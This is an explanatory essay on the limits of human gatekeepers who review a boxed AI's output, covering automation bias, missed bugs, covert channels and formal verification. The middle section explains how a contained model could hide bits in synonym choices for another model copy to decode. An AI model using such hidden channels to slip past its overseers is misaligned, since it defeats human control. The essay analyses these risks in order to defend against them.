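A gatekeeper who is unsure should admit it and hold the output back. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that this is hard when an answer is already on the screen. In five experiments, access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy only partly corrected this. When nothing was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

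How people are shown a model's advice can affect how well they judge it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two best answers did much better on questions the model had answered correctly, but no better on those it had got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Gatekeepers could therefore write down what they expect from a good answer before they read the model's answer.

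Telling reviewers that they are reading AI output may not make them check it better. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, software engineers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly.

### Output that the reviewer doesn't understand

None of these precautions helps a gatekeeper who could not recognize the flaw even with plenty of time. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a study in which 44 professional developers did security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They knew the researchers would assess security. No one wrote a fully secure program either way, and many did not realize theirs was insecure. The developers were writing code rather than reviewing it, but people who overlook a weakness in their own program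 may well overlook it in a model's.

Better tools can catch some, but not all, of what people miss. Anthropic estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some of the reviews reported errors in the papers' code, and one scientist wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find one. But the scientists still had to decide whether the AI was right. One checked a claim with Claude Code, and another thought a finding seemed correct but had not read all the code. The colleague who accepted Snowden's answer was in a similar position, because checking it properly would have taken much more work than asking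 the question.

A second model can share the first one's blind spots. In a small test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs on every attempt. For bugs that take knowledge of a particular field to recognize, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. For one function, all five reviews raised a different issue and declared the faulty code correct, so a gatekeeper who relied on them would have had no warning of the bug.

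Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to check its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

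The proposed remedy is to test the people instead of the output. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. They would need a deep understanding of the design and of what the code does, but would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because the field often cannot.

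Under a similar rule, gatekeepers would approve only what they can explain and refuse anything they do not understand. But a gatekeeper who learned the explanation from the model might repeat it fluently even if it is wrong. The rule would also block the kind of technology that "Alice" was there to deliver, which no human could have invented.

### What the text can carry besides its meaning

Even a gatekeeper who understands every word the model produces can't be sure that it has sent nothing else. *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, describes the underlying difficulty. Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be certain that it passes nothing to the program's owner.

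The program can still leak data even if it is blocked from sending messages or saving files. It may still legitimately send its owner a bill, and the amount could encode something about the data. It could also change how heavily it uses the computer, which other programs on the same machine might be able to detect. Lampson called a route that nobody intended for communication a *covert channel*.

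The text a gatekeeper approves for release from an AI box can carry hidden information. If a memo contains ten words that each have an equally good synonym, it can take 1,024 forms with the same meaning to the gatekeeper, and the choice among them can carry ten bits. Careful reading can't rule this out, because every version looks innocent.

A hidden message matters only if someone or something can decode it. An ordinary reader can't, but another copy of the model might, so the risk is greater if developers feed approved output to other AI systems. Hidden messages are also far too small to carry model weights, though a short signal might fit in one memo.

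The people who build the box must handle most of this. Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to stop separate experiments on the same hardware from communicating. They later suggested adding noise to approved outputs to destroy hidden messages. That could work for a picture or an ordinary memo, but it could ruin a computer program, because even a small change may alter what it does.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

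Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, which is the best case for an honest gatekeeper. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The check works no matter who suggested the numbers or why.

In a machine-checked proof, the model writes the mathematics in a formal language, and a separate program, such as Lean, accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. This works even if the proof is thousands of lines long and the gatekeeper can't understand it. The checker is as accurate on the last line as on the first, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. People still have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement being proved means what they think it means.

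Developers can do the same with software if they write an exact specification of what a program must do. People then have to check the specification instead of the code. The specification is usually shorter, but it can also contain mistakes. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the resulting list be in order, a program that deletes everything would pass, because an empty list is in order. Someone has to notice that the result must also contain all the original items. A proof that a program gives the right answer also doesn't show that it does nothing else, unless the specification rules out other behavior.

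A developer could restrict the boxed model to proofs that a proof checker can verify. The strictest version would keep the proof inside the box and release only the checker's result on a theorem that people had written, which would leave the model almost no room to persuade anyone or hide messages. Unlike a model's unsupported claim that a chemical process is safe, a positive result can't be false unless the checker has a flaw. However, mathematicians would learn that a theorem is true but not why, and the reasons are often more useful to them.

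How much a check leaves to the gatekeeper depends on the output.

| Output | Available check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A program verifies every step. | Whether the theorem says what they meant |
| Delivery schedule | A program adds up the costs and looks for broken rules. | Whether the rules cover everything important |
| Software with an exact specification | A program verifies a proof that the code meets it. | Whether the specification excludes harmful side effects |
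| Other software | Tests on chosen cases | How it behaves in all other cases |
| Design for a drug or machine | Experiments | Rare or delayed harm, and whether the experiments are safe |
| Advice or a forecast | Later events | Nearly everything, at the time of the decision |

The first three rows could include valuable work, and a box limited to them would be much safer than one that lets out free text. But most software has no exact specification, and much of what people would want from a very capable system falls in the last two rows. For a new drug or machine, the decisive checks happen outside the box, so people have to act on the model's design before they know whether it is safe. Starting with a small prototype that is easy to shut down protects engineers from faults that appear early and on a small scale, but not from a design that fails only after many people depend on it.
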